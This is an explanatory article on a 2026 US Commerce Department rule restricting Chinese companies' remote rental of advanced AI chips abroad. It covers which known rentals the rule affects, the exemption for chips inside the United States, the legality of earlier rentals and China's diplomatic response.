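| Shenzhen University, AWS | Perhaps one server with eight H100s | 0.01 |
| Tsinghua University, host unknown | 80 A100s | 0.03 |
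| USTC's Suzhou institute, host unknown | 4,000 A100s | 1.7 |
| ByteDance, Nscale in Norway | 2,000 B200s | 6 |
| INF Tech, Indonesia | 2,300 B200s | 7 |
| Tencent, Oracle in Southeast Asia, reportedly cancelled | 100,000, type not named | 42 if A100s, 132 if H100s |
| ByteDance, Aolani in Malaysia | 36,000 B200s, planned | More than 100 |
| ByteDance, Oracle in Southeast Asia | Not public | Probably hundreds |

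Shenzhen University would need no licence today, even if the servers it rented were in Tokyo. In theory, its $28,000 could have paid for 95 H100 servers, just enough to exceed the threshold, for about three hours. But AWS is unlikely to give a small customer that many at once, and a university has little use for them for so short a time. The rental could matter only if BIS adds up the rentals of all Chinese customers in a data centre, in which case it would contribute about 1% of the threshold.

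USTC's request is above the threshold, but the rule would probably have little effect on it. If an American provider had supplied the 4,000 A100s from Singapore, the provider would now need a licence to continue. But the host is more likely a computing centre in Hefei, which already needed a licence to receive new A100s before November, so threatening it with future export restrictions would achieve little.

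The rule matters most for Oracle's business with ByteDance in Southeast Asia. The number of chips is not public, but it hardly matters here because 758 H100s would be only about 0.13% of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates for the Nusajaya campus. If ByteDance rents from Oracle in Johor on anything like the scale that SemiAnalysis describes, Oracle needs a licence both to install more chips for ByteDance and to keep serving it after 17 February.

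The recommender exemption could cover part of Oracle's business with ByteDance, such as GPUs used to recommend videos to TikTok users in Indonesia. It would not cover training language models, which the Financial Times' sources said ByteDance was doing in the region.

The rule applies to Aolani and Nscale as well as Oracle, so if Oracle has to give up a ByteDance contract, ByteDance cannot move it to either of them unless BIS licenses one provider and not another.

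### Are chips inside the United States covered?

The 2026 rule would almost certainly not cover these cases, because a supplier needs a licence only for an export, a re-export or an in-country transfer. BIS describes the requirement as applying to data centres "wherever located", which Stan summarises as any data centre, anywhere. Read alone, the phrase would include Oracle's sites in Virginia, but it refers to where the chips are going.

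Under the export regulations, an export sends an item out of the United States, a re-export sends it from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer changes its user or use within a single foreign country. Delivering an H100 from a warehouse in California to a data centre in Virginia is none of these. Shipping one to Virginia from Taiwan, where most of Nvidia's chips are made, is not covered either, because the regulations do not count the United States as a foreign country. If Oracle rents that chip to ByteDance over a network, it is not exporting the chip, because the chip stays in Virginia.

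BIS's descriptions of the rule support this reading. The rule's summary refers to "overseas data centers", and the announcement refers to data centres "in third countries". The Remote Access Security Act would redefine "export", partly to cover chips inside the United States.

ByteDance's 2024 rental from Oracle would therefore still be lawful under export controls, regardless of how many H100s it involved or whether they trained a recommender or a chatbot. Oracle could also add new chips for ByteDance in Virginia without a licence. In the November rule, BIS also removed a control on AI models' trained parameters that it had created under the AI Diffusion Rule but never enforced. ByteDance could therefore still send finished models to China, a risk that people at American cloud providers raised in 2024.

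The 90-day provision refers to "any data center" that already serves Chinese-headquartered companies, without the word "overseas". BIS could conceivably use it to restrict Oracle's future exports because of a rental in Virginia, although that would be a strained reading. If Oracle ran its American and Malaysian sites for ByteDance as a single system, BIS might also count the American chips under the rule on linked data centres when deciding whether a shipment to Malaysia needs a licence.

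The gap gives Chinese companies a reason to move their rentals to the United States. Before the rule existed, Tan warned that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage them to rent from American ones. Chinese companies have so far seemed to prefer Asia, probably to avoid American intelligence agencies, but with fewer chips available there, more may accept that risk.

### Were the earlier rentals legal after all?

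Until November, lawyers and journalists generally agreed that renting was legal. In January 2026, lawyers at Baker McKenzie wrote that BIS "has not broadly regulated mere remote access", according to Robinson. But they noted 2025 guidance in which BIS warned that supplying computing power to train models for Chinese companies could trigger its catch-all controls. Those controls mainly concern weapons and military intelligence, so they would not normally affect a commercial chatbot.

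The introduction to the November rule has reopened the question of whether supplying chips for these clusters already required a licence. BIS calls the new requirement "a logical extension of existing controls" and writes that suppliers already needed a licence to export advanced GPUs "for" entities headquartered in China. *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*, a briefing on a trade-law site, summarises earlier guidance as concerning exports "to" such entities. The difference could be worth billions of dollars. Aolani's 36,000 B200s would go to Aolani, which would own them, but they could arguably be "for" ByteDance. If so, supplying chips for such a cluster could have required a licence even before November.

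Morrison Foerster considers BIS's assertions about earlier deployments contestable but warns clients about enforcement risk. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* says the rule narrows BIS's 2009 and 2014 position on cloud computing without entirely reversing it.

The traditional view is stronger for ordinary rentals. BIS had published its interpretation, providers relied on it for more than a decade, and the agency says it is "establishing new restrictions". Even supporters of the rule describe the earlier situation as a gap in the law. John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on China, said the rule would close "loopholes China has been exploiting for years" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

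The risk is greater for a supplier that shipped chips to a neocloud knowing that the whole cluster was for one Chinese company. It is negligible for AWS in the Shenzhen University case, because AWS presumably did not buy its servers for that customer. The argument also does not apply to ByteDance's rental in the US, because nothing was exported.

### How did China react?

Two Chinese ministries criticised the rule the day after its release. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called it "typical economic coercion" and "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Long-arm jurisdiction means applying one country's laws to business in other countries, and that complaint has some basis. A Malaysian company now needs American permission to rent chips it already owns to a Chinese customer, and BIS has threatened import restrictions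 and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion.

The commerce ministry said China would take countermeasures if the United States insisted "on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Neither ministry named a specific measure. *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the warning came days before a summit between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump. Both governments therefore had reason to treat the rule as a bargaining point.

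China has retaliated against export controls before. In 2025, when the United States extended its controls to the majority-owned subsidiaries of restricted Chinese companies, China imposed sweeping limits on exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for powerful magnets. China was also responding to American tariffs, and both sides later suspended their measures for a year. Tan writes that China still controls 93% of the world's magnet manufacturing, on which the American defence industry depends.
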